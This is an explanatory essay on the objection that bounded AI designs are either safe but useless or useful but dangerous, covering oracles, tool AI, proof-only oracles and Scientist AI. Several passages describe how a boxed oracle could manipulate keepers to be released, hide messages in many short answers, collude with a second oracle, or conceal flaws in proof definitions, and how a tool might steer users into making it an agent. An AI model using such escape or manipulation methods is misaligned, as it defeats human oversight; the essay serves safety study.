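# The objection that safe AI designs are too weak and strong ones unsafe

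## The argument and the terms it uses

Many proposals in AI safety try to make a powerful AI system safe by restricting it, for example by letting it only answer questions or change the world only a little. Such a proposal is a bounded design, meaning that its safety comes from a limit on what the system can do, output, change or optimise, whatever values the system has. The standard objection is that a limit tight enough to make the system safe makes it useless, and a limit loose enough to make it useful leaves it dangerous. Eliezer Yudkowsky states the objection briefly in *Safe but useless*, a wiki note he last edited in June 2016. Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group in Berkeley that works on the risks of advanced AI.

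Yudkowsky illustrates the objection with scissors. Safety scissors that are only just sharp enough to cut paper can still do some damage if somebody tries hard enough. Wrapping the blades in foam rubber makes them safe but unable to cut paper. A defender of the design could reply that the scissors might still cut clay, but Yudkowsky rejects this defence unless somebody can name a very useful thing to do by cutting clay. He compares the foam-covered scissors to an AI that can report only that a given theorem has a proof. Such an AI is probably safe, but nobody knows how to save the world with it. He offers a rock as an ideal model of a safe but useless agent.

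The note states the accusation in two ways: making an AI safe by the proposed method leaves it useless or, "conversely", an AI powerful enough to be useful remains dangerous. These are the same claim, since each is the contrapositive of the other. A critic can therefore ask what a safe system is useful for, or what keeps a useful system from doing harm.

The idea predates the note. In 2014 the philosopher Nick Bostrom considered "stunting" an AI by running it on slow hardware, limiting its memory or feeding it data from one narrow field, such as peptide chemistry. According to a summary of his book from the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, an AI stunted too much is just another piece of dumb software, while one stunted too little can overcome its handicaps. Narrow data may not help, because a very intelligent system might infer a great deal from facts that look harmless to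 people. This is a weaker claim than saying that no amount of stunting works, since a right amount may exist but be hard to find.

### Premises and thresholds

Written out, the argument has four premises.

1. The limit is all that makes the system safe. Its builders do not know that its aims are good, so the limit has to hold even if they are bad.
2. The design is worth building only if the system can do some job that matters.
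3. That job takes a great deal of general ability, in whatever form the limit lets through.
4. A system that has this ability, and enough freedom to use it on the job, could also use it to cause a catastrophe if its aims were wrong.

If all four hold, every setting of the limit that permits the job also permits the catastrophe. That conclusion is the safety-capability dilemma.

Few people would dispute that a design has to be useful. In *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, Hubinger (2020) considers the proposal to "do nothing". It has no chance of leading directly to an existential catastrophe, but he finds it as unacceptable as an unsafe proposal because it doesn't improve on what would have happened anyway.

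The argument depends more on its premises about general ability. Arbital's *Limited AGI*, an article in an online encyclopedia of AI alignment, begins its case for them with the internal structure of an artificial general intelligence (AGI). An AGI's particular skills would come from a more general architecture, rather than from separate handcrafted modules for thinking about cars and planes. Its designers therefore could not make one module strong and leave the other weak, and the architecture might have no natural place to limit a single skill.

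Two thresholds make the argument more exact. The danger threshold is the capability level above which a system could cause a catastrophe if its aims were wrong. The usefulness threshold is the level that the system must reach to do what its proponents need from it. Both depend on how tight the limit is. Let *k* stand for the setting of the limit (for a system that answers questions, perhaps the number of words it may print), and let *D*(*k*) and *U*(*k*) be the danger and usefulness thresholds at that setting. The system is both safe enough and useful enough if its capability lies above *U*(*k*) and below *D*(*k*). This range is the sweet spot, and it exists only where *U*(*k*) is smaller than *D*(*k*). A bounded design therefore fails if

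*U*(*k*) ≥ *D*(*k*) for every setting *k*,

and a single setting with the inequality the other way round is enough to rescue it.

Tightening a limit can raise both the danger threshold and the usefulness threshold. A system that may print only one word has to be cleverer to be dangerous than one that may print a book, but it also has to be cleverer to be useful. The limit works only if it raises the danger threshold above the usefulness threshold. For the foam-covered scissors, the usefulness threshold is effectively infinite, because no amount of skill will make them cut paper.

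A system below its danger threshold is passively safe, meaning it is too weak to do great harm whatever its aims. A system above the threshold need not do any harm, but its good behaviour depends on its aims, and a bounded design was meant to avoid that dependence.

### Two ways of being too weak

People who call a bounded design useless may mean either of two things. Task insufficiency is the objection that the system cannot do a particular task that matters. Competitive insufficiency is the objection that it can do the task but will lose to unbounded rivals.

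When the complaint is task insufficiency, the task sets the usefulness threshold. For example, the ability needed to design a vaccine for a certain disease does not depend on what other laboratories have built, so a system that is good enough for the task remains so even if they build stronger ones.

Under competitive insufficiency, the usefulness threshold depends instead on rival systems. Suppose the best unbounded system at time *t* has capability *R*(*t*), and users will accept a bounded system only if it trails by no more than a margin *m*. The usefulness threshold is then *R*(*t*) − *m*, which rises as fast as the rivals improve. If the danger threshold stays fixed, an unchanged design can have a sweet spot one year and lose it the next.

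Hubinger distinguishes two kinds of competitiveness. A proposal is training-competitive if a team with a reasonable lead could use it without losing that lead. It is performance-competitive if the finished system would do what people want from advanced AI, for example by filling the economic niches they want AGI to fill. A proposal can meet either condition without meeting the other. An efficient training method may produce a system that nobody wants, and an excellent system may take so many resources to train that a less careful team finishes first.

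Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, raised an objection about competitiveness in the comments on Arbital's *Task-directed AGI*, an article about systems that carry out limited orders from a user. He argued that such a system needs a human for every medium- or long-term decision, which would soon become impractical, though he did not deny that it could do useful work. A human making such a decision may also have to consult other AI systems, which need human decisions of their own. The human effort required could then grow exponentially, whereas a fixed increase, say a hundredfold, might have been bearable. Christiano preferred a system that predicts the instruction a human would have given.

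### Pivotal acts

Task insufficiency is judged against a particular task, and the writers around MIRI have chosen a very large one, a pivotal act. They ask whether a bounded system could carry it out. Arbital's *Pivotal act* defines the term broadly as an action that will make a large positive difference a billion years later. By late 2021 researchers were using it for good events that decisively settle a win or make one much more likely. The most important kind for bounded designs is a single action that would stop anyone else from causing an AI catastrophe.

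Curing cancer or making a billion dollars on the stock market is not a pivotal act by this standard, because the next laboratory could still build a dangerous AI afterwards. Scanning the brains of fifty researchers and running the scans at 10,000 times normal speed would qualify, because the simulated researchers could do decades or centuries of unhurried work on alignment, the problem of giving AI systems the aims their makers intend, while far less time passed for everyone else. Arbital compares AI development to dealing cards from a deck in which red aces are good superintelligences and black aces are bad ones. A card that changed the remaining aces from 10% red to 90% red would be pivotal, but one that raised the chance of a red ace from 50% to 51% would not be, though it would be highly desirable.

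The definition of a pivotal act is deliberately strict because people can argue that almost any project influences the far future through a chain of indirect benefits. For example, a better tool for mathematicians advances mathematics, which is relevant to alignment. A loose definition would let advocates of a weak system use such an argument to escape the objection. Under the strict definition, they have to name a pivotal act such that an AI that could perform it, but could not do some other things, would be much safer to build.

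The objection is compatible with limiting AI systems. In *Minimality principle* (2017), Yudkowsky argues for limits because a marginally more powerful AI is marginally more dangerous. He concludes that the first AGI should carry out the least dangerous plan for preventing the AGIs that follow it from destroying the world six months later. He measures a plan's danger by the kind of thinking the AI must do to execute it, not by how risky the physical steps look. So he too wants the weakest system that will suffice, and the disagreement is about how weak that system can be.

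Yudkowsky's essay *AGI Ruin* (2022), a list of reasons to expect AGI to kill everyone, argues that there is no weak pivotal act, meaning one that an AI could perform while being weak enough to be passively safe. Critch (2022) quotes the passage at length in *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* and agrees with it. If people could stop every dangerous AI project without advanced AI, they could do it now. Yudkowsky holds that they cannot, because the people running those projects do not want to stop and are about as capable as the people who would stop them. They would therefore need a system that can do things they could not work out how to do themselves, and he concludes that no such system is safe merely because it is weak.

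Yudkowsky's example of a large enough act is burning all GPUs, the chips on which developers train AI. He contrasts it with setting GPT-4 loose on Twitter to supply scientifically literate arguments, which he thinks would be "cool" but would prevent nothing. Critch holds that many institutions together could achieve what no single act safely can. In a reply to him, Yudkowsky explained that he had said "burn all GPUs" to be frank about how frightening such measures are.

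A pivotal act does not fit neatly under either kind of insufficiency. It is a task that a system either can or cannot do, but because the task is to stop rivals, the ability required may grow as more of them come close to building something dangerous.

### The 2025 restatement

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, also of MIRI, returned to the argument in the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, on a page titled *What if AI companies only deploy their AIs for non-dangerous actions?* Their main example, which came from conversations with senior figures in AI, is an AI with great rhetorical skill that would persuade politicians around the world to ban dangerous AI development. The AI would only talk, without access to robots or a biology laboratory.

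Yudkowsky and Soares object to the plan on ethical grounds, and they also deny that "just talking" is a narrow task. People would be wary of an AI known to be able to convince anyone of anything. If one world leader talked to it and came away with completely different views, few others would volunteer to go next. To succeed despite this, the AI would have to predict how people might react to anything it could say and steer them towards an outcome that is hard to reach. That takes a detailed model of human beings and the ability to think at least the thoughts that humans can think. Developers train modern AI systems rather than designing them part by part. An AI trained to drive red cars will also drive blue ones, and developers likewise cannot make this ability work only on politicians.

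As in 2022, the argument depends on what people can already do. If good arguments are enough to persuade world leaders, people can present them today, but if persuasion takes much more than that, it requires a dangerous capability. The supplement extends the point to AIs that would do alignment research and to AIs that would invent technology to prevent the spread of dangerous AI. In the latter case, people would struggle to tell whether the blueprints for a radically new device were safe to follow.

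Yudkowsky and Soares make a different complaint about the proposals that do keep the AI weak, which is that there is often "a sort of shell game going on". When asked how the AI could be dangerous, proponents picture a system confined to a narrow domain, such as proofs of chosen mathematical statements, but when asked how it would save the world, they picture something close to an unfettered general AI. They assume that somebody will think of a statement whose proof would change everything. They are therefore setting the danger threshold for a tightly limited AI and the usefulness threshold for a loosely limited one, when the two can be meaningfully compared only under the same limit.

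Yudkowsky and Soares think narrow AI systems have small effects because they are narrow. When computers surpassed humans at chess in the 1990s, no vast economic change followed. The chatbot ChatGPT led people to expect such a change, while IBM's chess computer Deep Blue had not, and Yudkowsky and Soares attribute the difference to ChatGPT's greater generality. *AGI Ruin* states flatly that no weak pivotal act exists. The supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* is more guarded about whether a narrow system could ever be enough. In it, Yudkowsky and Soares report that they have found no plan that is both narrow and effective, and that they suspect this is no coincidence.

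### Five bounded designs

Critics have raised the objection against five designs in particular, each with a different limit. *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) defines an oracle as an AI that can take no action except to answer questions. *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (Karnofsky, 2012) proposes tool AI, which works out which action would best serve a given purpose and displays the result, much as Google Maps displays a route, while humans decide whether to act on it. *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences* (Armstrong and Levinstein, 2017) describes an agent that pursues an ordinary goal but incurs a penalty for changing the world beyond its task. Jessica Taylor devised the quantilizer, which MIRI's *New paper* (2015) introduced to a wider audience. It ranks the actions from a trusted source, such as the things a human might do, and picks at random from the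 top fraction *q* instead of taking the best. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) reports tests at Google DeepMind of one version of a myopic agent, which learns to maximise only the reward for its present step, including an overseer's judgement of how useful that step will prove later.

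## Oracles that only answer questions

An oracle only answers questions and leaves everything else to people. In *Dreams of Friendliness* (2008), Yudkowsky wrote that people occasionally proposed such a system, usually adding that it would need no goals because it would "just answer questions".

Yudkowsky replied that finding good answers is itself a kind of optimisation. Nearly all possible outputs are worthless, so a system that reliably finds the few good ones has to choose what to learn, which methods to try and perhaps how to improve its own code. People overlook this work because they don't notice themselves doing it. Someone who glances at a watch and says "7:30" is not aware of pursuing a goal, but the answer depends on wanting to reply and on skills learned since infancy. He concluded that an oracle would contain a powerful search process with side effects that its builders might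 not foresee. He imagined an oracle that fills the universe with tiny users who ask easy questions.

### Why a box is not enough

Proponents often suggest sealing the oracle in a box, so that it can affect the world only by talking. Yudkowsky replied that "human beings are not secure systems". *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*, a companion to the 2012 paper *Thinking Inside the Box* by Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, describes how an oracle might exploit its keepers by promising them an end to poverty and disease or by playing on their rivalries. The oracle could also do harm without leaving the box, by supplying technology with a hidden flaw or by becoming so important to the economy that nobody dares to switch it off.

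The companion paper's evidence for the power of persuasion is a role-playing experiment. Yudkowsky played a boxed AI, and other people played gatekeepers who would receive $10 if they kept him in. He persuaded them to let him out in three of five attempts. Five attempts at such small stakes are weak evidence of how trained staff would behave, but an AI more capable than a human might also be more persuasive than Yudkowsky was.

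The paper still prefers oracles to AI systems that act on their own. A good box closes every route of escape except persuasion. People who disagree about politics and religion can also agree that a safe oracle should stay in its box and answer accurately, whereas each group would want an autonomous AI to have that group's values. The paper also recommends restricting the oracle's answers, for instance to "yes", "no" and "undetermined". An oracle would then need much longer to manipulate anyone, though many short answers could still add up to a hidden message.

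Confinement does not help with the questions people would most like to ask. Yudkowsky's example was "What is the code of an AI that always does the right thing?" To answer correctly, the oracle would need the same understanding of "the right thing" as the AI it was describing, so its builders would already have solved the problem they wanted it to solve.

### The counterfactual oracle

Armstrong and O'Rourke start from the worst case, in which the oracle is arbitrarily intelligent, at least one of its possible answers would lead to its release, and release brings the largest reward it can get. An oracle that maximises reward will then always give an answer that frees it.

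One remedy is to switch the oracle off as soon as it has answered, before anyone reads the answer. This removes its incentive to manipulate the reader but also its incentive to be right, and Armstrong and O'Rourke call this version "totally useless".

The counterfactual oracle solves the problem by erasing some answers at random. Usually the answer is kept, and the oracle shuts down with a reward of zero before people read it. Occasionally the answer is erased, and nobody ever reads it. An automatic system then uses a private copy to compare the answer with what actually happens, and rewards the oracle for its accuracy.

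Let *F* be the quantity in question, such as a share price in three months, and let *o* be the oracle's answer. Let *I* equal 1 if the draw erases the answer and 0 if it does not. The reward is

*R* = *I* × *S*(*F*, *o*),

where *S* is a proper scoring rule, a formula whose expected value is highest when the answer equals the expected value of *F*. A common choice is −(*F* − *o*)². Suppose that erasure has probability *p*, and that in the world where nobody reads the answer *F* has mean *m* and variance *v*. The oracle's expected reward is then

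−*p* × (*v* + (*m* − *o*)²).

Neither *m* nor *v* depends on *o*, because nobody can react to an unread answer. The best answer is therefore *o* = *m* for every *p* above zero.

If *p* is 0 in the formula, every answer gets the same reward, so the oracle has no reason to prefer a true one. If *p* is 1, the oracle gives its best answer, but people never see it. Both settings are safe but useless. At *p* = 0.01, the oracle has the same best answer as at *p* = 1, and people read 99 answers out of 100. Values between the extremes are also safe, because people read an answer only when the oracle's reward is already fixed at zero, so it can't gain reward by getting them to release it.

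Armstrong and O'Rourke tested the idea on a small neural network that had to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. In erased episodes, the companies earned fixed profits from 0 to 25. In the other episodes, investors reacted to the forecast, and a company earned 70% of its fixed profit plus 60% of the forecast. The network learned only from erased episodes, and its error in them fell to zero. Its error in the other episodes did not, because a company with a fixed profit of 6 earned 7.8 once investors had read a forecast of 6.

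That error results from the same feature that makes the design safe. An oracle rewarded for being right about the world in which people read its forecasts would predict 10.5 for the same company, since 70% of 6 plus 60% of 10.5 is 10.5. The forecast would be exactly right, but announcing it would have raised the company's profit. The counterfactual oracle isn't rewarded for such influence, but its users have to work out for themselves what publishing the forecast will change.

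The design suits questions whose answers a machine can later check, and it can handle many at once because the reward can be a sum of scores. It also suits warnings, because it predicts what will happen if nobody hears them. It can judge a new medical treatment only if doctors test the treatment whenever the draw erases the answer. It also requires that people not respond to an erasure by asking a second oracle the same question. Otherwise the first oracle would predict a world in which people read the second one's answer, rather than a world without forecasts.

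The argument for safety also assumes that the oracle maximises *R*. If training left it with some other aim, such as being free after the episode ends, zero reward would not deter it. A bounded design was supposed to be safe whatever values the system had. The counterfactual oracle meets that standard only in part, because its safety depends on the oracle having a harmless motive, and its builders have to know that training gave it that motive.

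### The low-bandwidth oracle

The other design in the same paper restricts what the oracle can say. People draw up a list of permitted answers, none of which could lead to the oracle's release, and the oracle picks one. The shortest list is "yes" and "no". To permit more general answers, the builders could estimate the length of the shortest dangerous message and allow only messages shorter than that.

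In Armstrong and O'Rourke's example, an oracle is given a list of *n* companies and asked whose shares will do best next week. If the company it chooses comes *r*th, the oracle receives a reward of (*n* − *r*)/(*n* − 1), which is 1 for the best company and 0 for the worst. The reward has to cover only a single question, because an oracle that cared about its total reward over many questions might give a series of answers that were each harmless but dangerous in combination.

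Adding oracles can bring back the same danger. Suppose that messages of up to 5 bits are safe, but a question has 1,024 possible answers and so needs 10 bits. Two oracles could each supply half the answer. This is safe if people can check the first half before they ask for the second. But if they can judge only the whole answer, the two oracles can each deliver half of a message that frees them both. The best questions therefore break into small parts whose answers people can check separately.

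People always read a low-bandwidth oracle's answer, so its forecasts can make themselves come true. If it names a company whose shares will rise, and investors buy them because of the forecast, the forecast itself can push up the price. Armstrong and O'Rorke recommend asking questions whose best answer is the same whether or not the oracle gives it.

Unlike the counterfactual design, this one can handle questions that are hard to score. To find the most promising project on a list, for example, people could fund the oracle's choice and another picked at random, then reward the oracle for how much better its choice turns out, even if that judgment is subjective. But people have to write the list, so even an oracle choosing among a thousand research plans cannot give them one they haven't thought of. A longer list would make the oracle more useful, but nobody knows how long it can be before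 it becomes unsafe.

### An oracle that outputs only proofs

People can accept a long answer from an oracle they don't trust if the answer is a formal mathematical proof. A simple program called a proof checker can confirm that each step follows from the last. If the oracle may output only proofs, and a trusted checker discards the invalid ones, a hostile oracle can't get people to believe a false theorem, and people don't have to read the proof themselves.

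In the version that Yudkowsky compares to foam-covered scissors, the checker outputs only a single bit, meaning that the theorem follows from the standard axioms of set theory. People could trust a "yes", though the oracle could still stay silent about a theorem it could prove, or choose when to answer.

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* restates his objection, that nobody knows how to save the world this way, by asking what people could prove that would keep the next AI from acquiring a biology laboratory and ruining the future. Some proponents answer that a worldwide regime should forbid every AI except provers. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that this might work, but say that the safety would then come entirely from the ban. Other proponents expect somebody to think of the right theorem. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that finding it is the hard part, because "I am safe to use" is not a mathematical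 statement. If people knew exactly what safety meant for a huge mass of computations, they could probably skip the proof and design a safe AI.

That last step is doubtful as a general claim, since a precise statement can be far easier to find than a proof. Fermat's Last Theorem fits on one line, but mathematicians took more than three centuries to prove it. An exact definition of a safe AI might also leave a huge amount of work for a prover. But nobody has such a definition, so the objection still holds without that step.

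### The machine-checked proofs of 2026

This argument was about a hypothetical machine until 2026, when AI systems began to prove major theorems in large numbers. Many of the proofs were written in Lean, a programming language with its own proof checker.

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers. According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, the average result took the equivalent of about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro. Most came from one prompt to one AI agent (Dent 2026, *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*).

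In November Anthropic proved VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture from the late 1970s about the limits of computation, and OpenAI released its own proof later the same day. The conjecture concerns the permanent, a quantity computed from a square grid of numbers in the same way as the determinant but without the minus signs. Computing the determinant of an *n*-by-*n* grid takes a number of additions and multiplications that grows only as a power of *n*. Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, explains that the permanent needs more. Anthropic's lower bound grows like exp(*c* × (log *n*)^(4/3)) for some constant *c*, and OpenAI's has 5/4 in place of 4/3. A power of *n* is exp(*k* × log *n*), so both bounds eventually exceed every power. Both proofs come with Lean code.

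This refutes the idea that an oracle confined to proofs would be scientifically useless. Researchers had worked towards VP ≠ VNP for decades as preparation for P ≠ NP, the most famous problem in their field. A proof-only oracle could do the work that matters if that work is advancing mathematics. But none of these theorems stops anyone from building a dangerous AI, so the challenge in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* to protect against other AI systems remains unanswered.

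Cryptography seems the most likely place to find a protective theorem. In *Every call* (2026), Aaronson describes VP ≠ VNP as a step towards proving P ≠ NP, which would for the first time make it possible to prove modern cryptography secure. He calls P ≠ NP necessary but not sufficient for such a proof. P ≠ NP means that some problems are hard to solve even though their solutions are easy to check, but a secure cipher must generate problems that are hard nearly every time.

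The same mathematical skill can break ciphers. Aaronson had specific information that the AI laboratories would soon announce a major advance in theoretical code-breaking, though it posed no imminent danger to systems in use. He added that it would be "astonishing" luck if every current protocol survived the new AI mathematicians. A checker would pass a valid proof that some fast method breaks a widely used cipher, even though publishing the proof could be dangerous, because it checks only whether the answer is true.

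Proofs about software offer clearer protection. De Moura (2026) reports in *Lean* that in February 2026 a general-purpose AI rewrote zlib, a widely used compression library, in Lean and proved that the new code was correct for every possible input. De Moura also told a meeting in Paris that in April the makers of Signal, a messaging service that protects the messages of more than 100 million people, and two partner organisations announced a project to verify Signal's protocol in Lean. Verified software would leave an intruder, human or AI, with fewer ways in, which might raise the danger threshold for systems that would have to break into computers to do harm. It would not stop anyone from training such a system or protect a biology laboratory.

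The 2026 proofs also show that a proof checker leaves people to judge whether a formal statement means what they think it means. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about formal mathematics, begins with this problem. It gives a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem that is false because Lean's natural numbers include zero and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean accepts this as a well-formed statement, though it would reject any attempt to prove it. About 45% of OpenAI's October papers came with some Lean code. For about 38 of the 290 theorems with code, the code does not state the paper's main result, though OpenAI had not said that it did.

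Such gaps are easy to find when the statement is short, but the formal statement of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem in algebra, depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions in a library that an AI wrote. Xena's author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked all of them carefully. An AI with bad aims could hide something in definitions like these and still produce a flawless proof. For a proof-only oracle to be safe, people would therefore have to write or check every definition behind the question, and a theorem about the safety of an AI system would probably need a great many.

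The output is also computer code, which somebody has to run. Xena's *FLT* (2026) reports that in September an internal Anthropic model completed a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 13 million lines of code. When Anthropic asked Xena's author to look at it, he first put it in an isolated part of his computer, because AI-written code could in theory delete his files. His machine ran out of memory, so Anthropic lent him one with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. Lean has also had a bug that let it accept invalid proofs. None of this casts doubt on the theorems, but a proof-only oracle built to withstand a hostile superintelligence would depend on every part of the system that runs and checks its proofs.

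General models did this work, not machines that can only prove theorems. OpenAI attributes its October results to an internal frontier model, which it also tests on other sciences and intends to release. When three computer scientists published a faster way to find the minimum-weight network connecting a set of points, they credited the main ideas to GPT-6.2 Astra, a general model available to the public. This supports the dilemma's premise that important jobs require much general ability. Nobody restricted these models to proofs. They wrote papers in English, and more than half of the October papers had no Lean code. A proof-only oracle with their ability would be a general AI with a filter on its output, and its safety would depend on nobody removing the filter.

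### Scientist AI

The designs described so far all assume an AI that might want to escape, and try to make escape impossible or worthless. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025), a group led by Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, instead proposes training a system that never acquires that wish, which they call Scientist AI. One part would produce theories to explain the available data, and another would use those theories to estimate how probable an answer is. The system could predict what agents do without being an agent itself. The group wants it to speed up research, including research on building smarter AI safely, and to check AI agents' plans for harm before the agents carry them out.

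*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) works out the theory of the part of the system that makes predictions. Two features of that part's training are meant to keep it from developing goals.

The predictor's training data separate facts from claims. If a claim appears on a web page, the predictor learns that it appeared there and estimates separately whether it is true. An ordinary language model learns to continue human text, and may pick up human drives such as self-preservation. The predictor is supposed to treat an expression of such a drive as another observation to explain.

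The predictor also learns from a fixed set of data, and nobody rewards it, or chooses between versions of it, according to what happened after people used its predictions. This amounts to a reply to Yudkowsky's point that finding answers is optimisation. Training does optimise the predictor, but only to explain existing data, so training does not reward it for changing the world to make its predictions come true.

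Before the system releases an answer, a guardrail uses the predictor to estimate how much the answer would raise the odds of a specified harm, compared with giving no answer. If the increase is too large, the system withholds the answer. The predictor is therefore dangerous if it underestimates harm, because the system can then release answers it should withhold.

The paper's main theorem limits the chance that training produces one. Imagine all possible predictors, sorted into bands by how well they fit the data. Let *r* be the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band before training, and let *c* be the largest factor by which training could increase that share. Then at every stage of training

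probability of a dangerous predictor ≤ *c* × *r*.

As an illustration, if one predictor in a billion were dangerous and training could multiply that share by at most a thousand, the risk would be at most one in a million. Bengio and colleagues argue that *r* is small because the harms they consider would take many coordinated underestimates, or very large ones, which are unlikely to arise by accident. They argue that *c* is small because nothing in the training rewards such a pattern. The theorem expresses a vague worry as two quantities that someone could try to estimate, but the case for safety depends on these arguments that both are small.

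A critic may reply that a goal-directed process could arise inside the predictor even without any reward for it. Bengio and colleagues answer that such a process would have to appear in the system's explanations for its predictions or produce a consistent pattern of errors, the rare case that the theorem covers. They concede that a network might have beliefs that it can't put into words, and that their method only partly solves this problem.

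Another objection is that most human writing consists of claims, so the predictor would get little direct practice in judging facts. Under the proposal, the predictor has to consider whether X is true whenever it explains why someone asserted X, so it practises on every claim. Experiments are needed to settle whether this works outside mathematics and formal science. The paper sets requirements for sorting facts from claims but does not give a finished method.

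The 2026 paper presents accuracy and safety as products of the same training, which would contradict the safety-capability dilemma. However, its safety theorem does not show that the predictor would predict well, which depends on separate assumptions about learning and language. The theorem also does not cover misuse, honest mistakes or any agent that people build around the predictor. The last omission matters a great deal because the 2025 paper explains how to turn Scientist AI into an agent. A user asks it how to achieve a goal, follows its answer, reports the result and asks again. Bengio and colleagues want technical safeguards, security and law to prevent this.

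### If somebody else runs an unsafe system

Even a perfectly safe oracle protects nobody from an AI that other people build. A commenter on *Dreams of Friendliness* pointed out in 2008 that people read and act on advice slowly, so anyone who built only an oracle might be overrun by robots from a rival who chose differently. This problem, called competitive insufficiency, is also economic, since an AI that can act for itself is worth more to its owner.

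Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, answers this objection in *In defense of Oracle ("Tool") AI research*. He assumes that people have learned to build safe and capable oracles, and asks whether competition would make them pointless. He mainly replies that every safe design has this problem. An agent that has to limit its impact will achieve less than one that does not, so somebody will always be tempted to build the more dangerous kind. He argues that people will have to agree at some point to stop, and suggests stopping at oracles, which could already help them develop technology and make better decisions.

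On this view, the world needs a global regime in any case, so it is no objection to oracles that the regime would do the protecting. The oracle determines how much people can still get from AI while obeying the regime. The proofs of 2026 suggest that they could get a lot, at least in mathematics. Bengio and colleagues made a similar point in 2025. They saw global coordination as the only way out of the race between companies and countries, and hoped it would be easier to achieve if people could safely have many of AI's benefits.

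Byrnes also thought that a ban on everything beyond oracles would be easier to enforce than other bans. "AGIs are not allowed to do anything except output pixels onto a screen" is a simple rule, and outside inspectors might be able to check compliance. A rule that allowed agents with a sufficiently low impact would lead to endless argument about how low is low enough. Commenters on his post doubted that the ban would work. People could remain formally in charge while approving whatever the AI recommended, and companies under competitive pressure would insist that each upgrade was still permitted. Byrnes added a note in 2022 that the post contains errors and no longer reflects his thinking.

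Byrnes's remaining argument is that oracles would make the rule technically harder to break. A rogue employee might only need to delete a few restrictions from a safe agent, but would have to do more to turn an oracle into an agent. Even then, Byrnes thought this barrier was probably not very high. If Bengio and colleagues are right about how to convert their own system, the employee would need little more than a program that carries out each answer and returns the result.

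## Tool AI that advises while humans act

A tool AI recommends actions and leaves people to carry them out. Karnofsky (2012), then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, proposed this in a post explaining why he would not recommend donations to the Singularity Institute, which later became MIRI. One of his objections was that the institute seemed to assume any advanced AI would be an agent.

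Karnofsky described tools and agents as programs with two steps, which differ only in the second.

1. Calculate which action *A* would maximise some parameter *P*, given a data set *D*.
2. An agent executes *A*. A tool displays *A*, together with its likely effects and other actions that score well.

Karnofsky's example was Google Maps, which scores possible routes by distance and likely traffic and shows the best one. A driver who dislikes the route can change the settings or ignore the advice. He argued that the program has no reason to trick anyone, because it has no goal that depends on what the driver chooses.

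The post *Tools versus agents* applies the idea to an AI that is asked to "prevent human suffering" and comes up with two plans, killing everyone and curing all diseases. If the AI were an agent and scored the first plan higher, it would carry that plan out, but a person shown both plans would presumably choose the second.

Karnofsky thought that writers on oracles pictured an agent trapped in a box, whereas a tool would have no wants and so would not need containing. His design limits only what the system does with its calculations, which is to report them to people instead of acting on them, so the calculations can be as powerful as the builders can make them. He therefore expected a general-purpose tool to be "extraordinarily useful", even for designing safe agents, since people could study its predictions without fearing deception. He also thought tools were the most likely form of advanced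 AI, because nearly all existing software could run as a tool. For example, Watson, IBM's quiz-playing program, could list its candidate answers with their scores.

He answered two technical objections. If a tool had to improve itself, people could run the process for a fixed number of rounds and end up with a better tool. If it needed more data, it could recommend what to collect, and people could let it collect data unsupervised once experience had shown that this worked as intended.

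### The difficulty of displaying a plan

Yudkowsky replied in 2012 that showing someone a plan is harder than it sounds in English. A route fits on a map, but a plan to cure a disease has far more consequences than anyone can read, so the tool has to choose what to tell the user. To choose well, it has to predict what the user would believe after each possible explanation and pick the one with the best score.

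The result then depends on what the score measures. In an example Yudkowsky borrowed from a commenter, a patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The tool replies that death is certain and close. The patient commits suicide, so the disease is gone, the cure cost nothing and the forecast was correct. Scoring explanations by the outcome instead of their accuracy would reward lies that lead to the desired outcome.

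The user may also be unable to check the plan. If someone had asked Deep Blue why it recommended a pawn move, the full answer would have been a search tree with billions of branches. A tool might also recommend a DNA sequence whose protein would cure cancer. Before AlphaFold made this check much easier, people could not have confirmed for themselves how that protein would fold.

Yudkowsky doubted that the first step could stay simple either. Computer scientists took about 30 years to write a program that could solve any Rubik's Cube in at most 20 moves. A tool that planned better than humanity would have to do original research of this kind and write its own code. He also disputed that tools are the normal form of software. Computers reallocate their memory and cars change their fuel mix without human approval.

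He argued that the mathematics of a safe tool is not much easier to get right than that of a safe agent. In a comment on Karnofsky's post, he wrote that he did not mean "to completely deny the existence of a safety differential" between the two.

*Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) offers a partial answer to the problem of manipulation by separating two ways of optimising advice. A system could consider every message it might send and pick the one with the best expected result. This method rewards manipulation, because part of a message's effect comes from how it sways the reader. Alternatively, the system could estimate the result of each action the reader might choose, assuming the reader chooses it. This method doesn't reward the system for swaying the choice. The patient would get a list of treatments with their costs and chances of success. Somebody still has to decide which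 treatments to list and how to summarise them, and Drexler grants that competition may favour systems whose messages are "perversely appealing".

### A plan to turn the tool into an agent

In *Tools want to become agents*, Armstrong describes a plan that a tool might recommend for almost any goal. The best plans make the best use of the resources the user controls, such as money and energy. The tool is one of those resources, perhaps the cleverest, so the best plan it can find may be to turn itself into an agent with that goal. The cleverer the tool, the better this plan becomes. This need not be explicit in the plan, which might have people copy the software into another system, or consult the tool so often and follow its advice so faithfully that the tool is in effect in charge.

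This argument assumes only that the tool searches well, not that it wants anything. But the tool cannot carry out the plan, so the danger depends on what people do with it. If the plan openly recommends building an agent, they can refuse, though they may be tempted because doing so is efficient. If the conversion is a side effect in a long plan, they may approve it without noticing. This is again the problem of checking that Yudkowsky raised.

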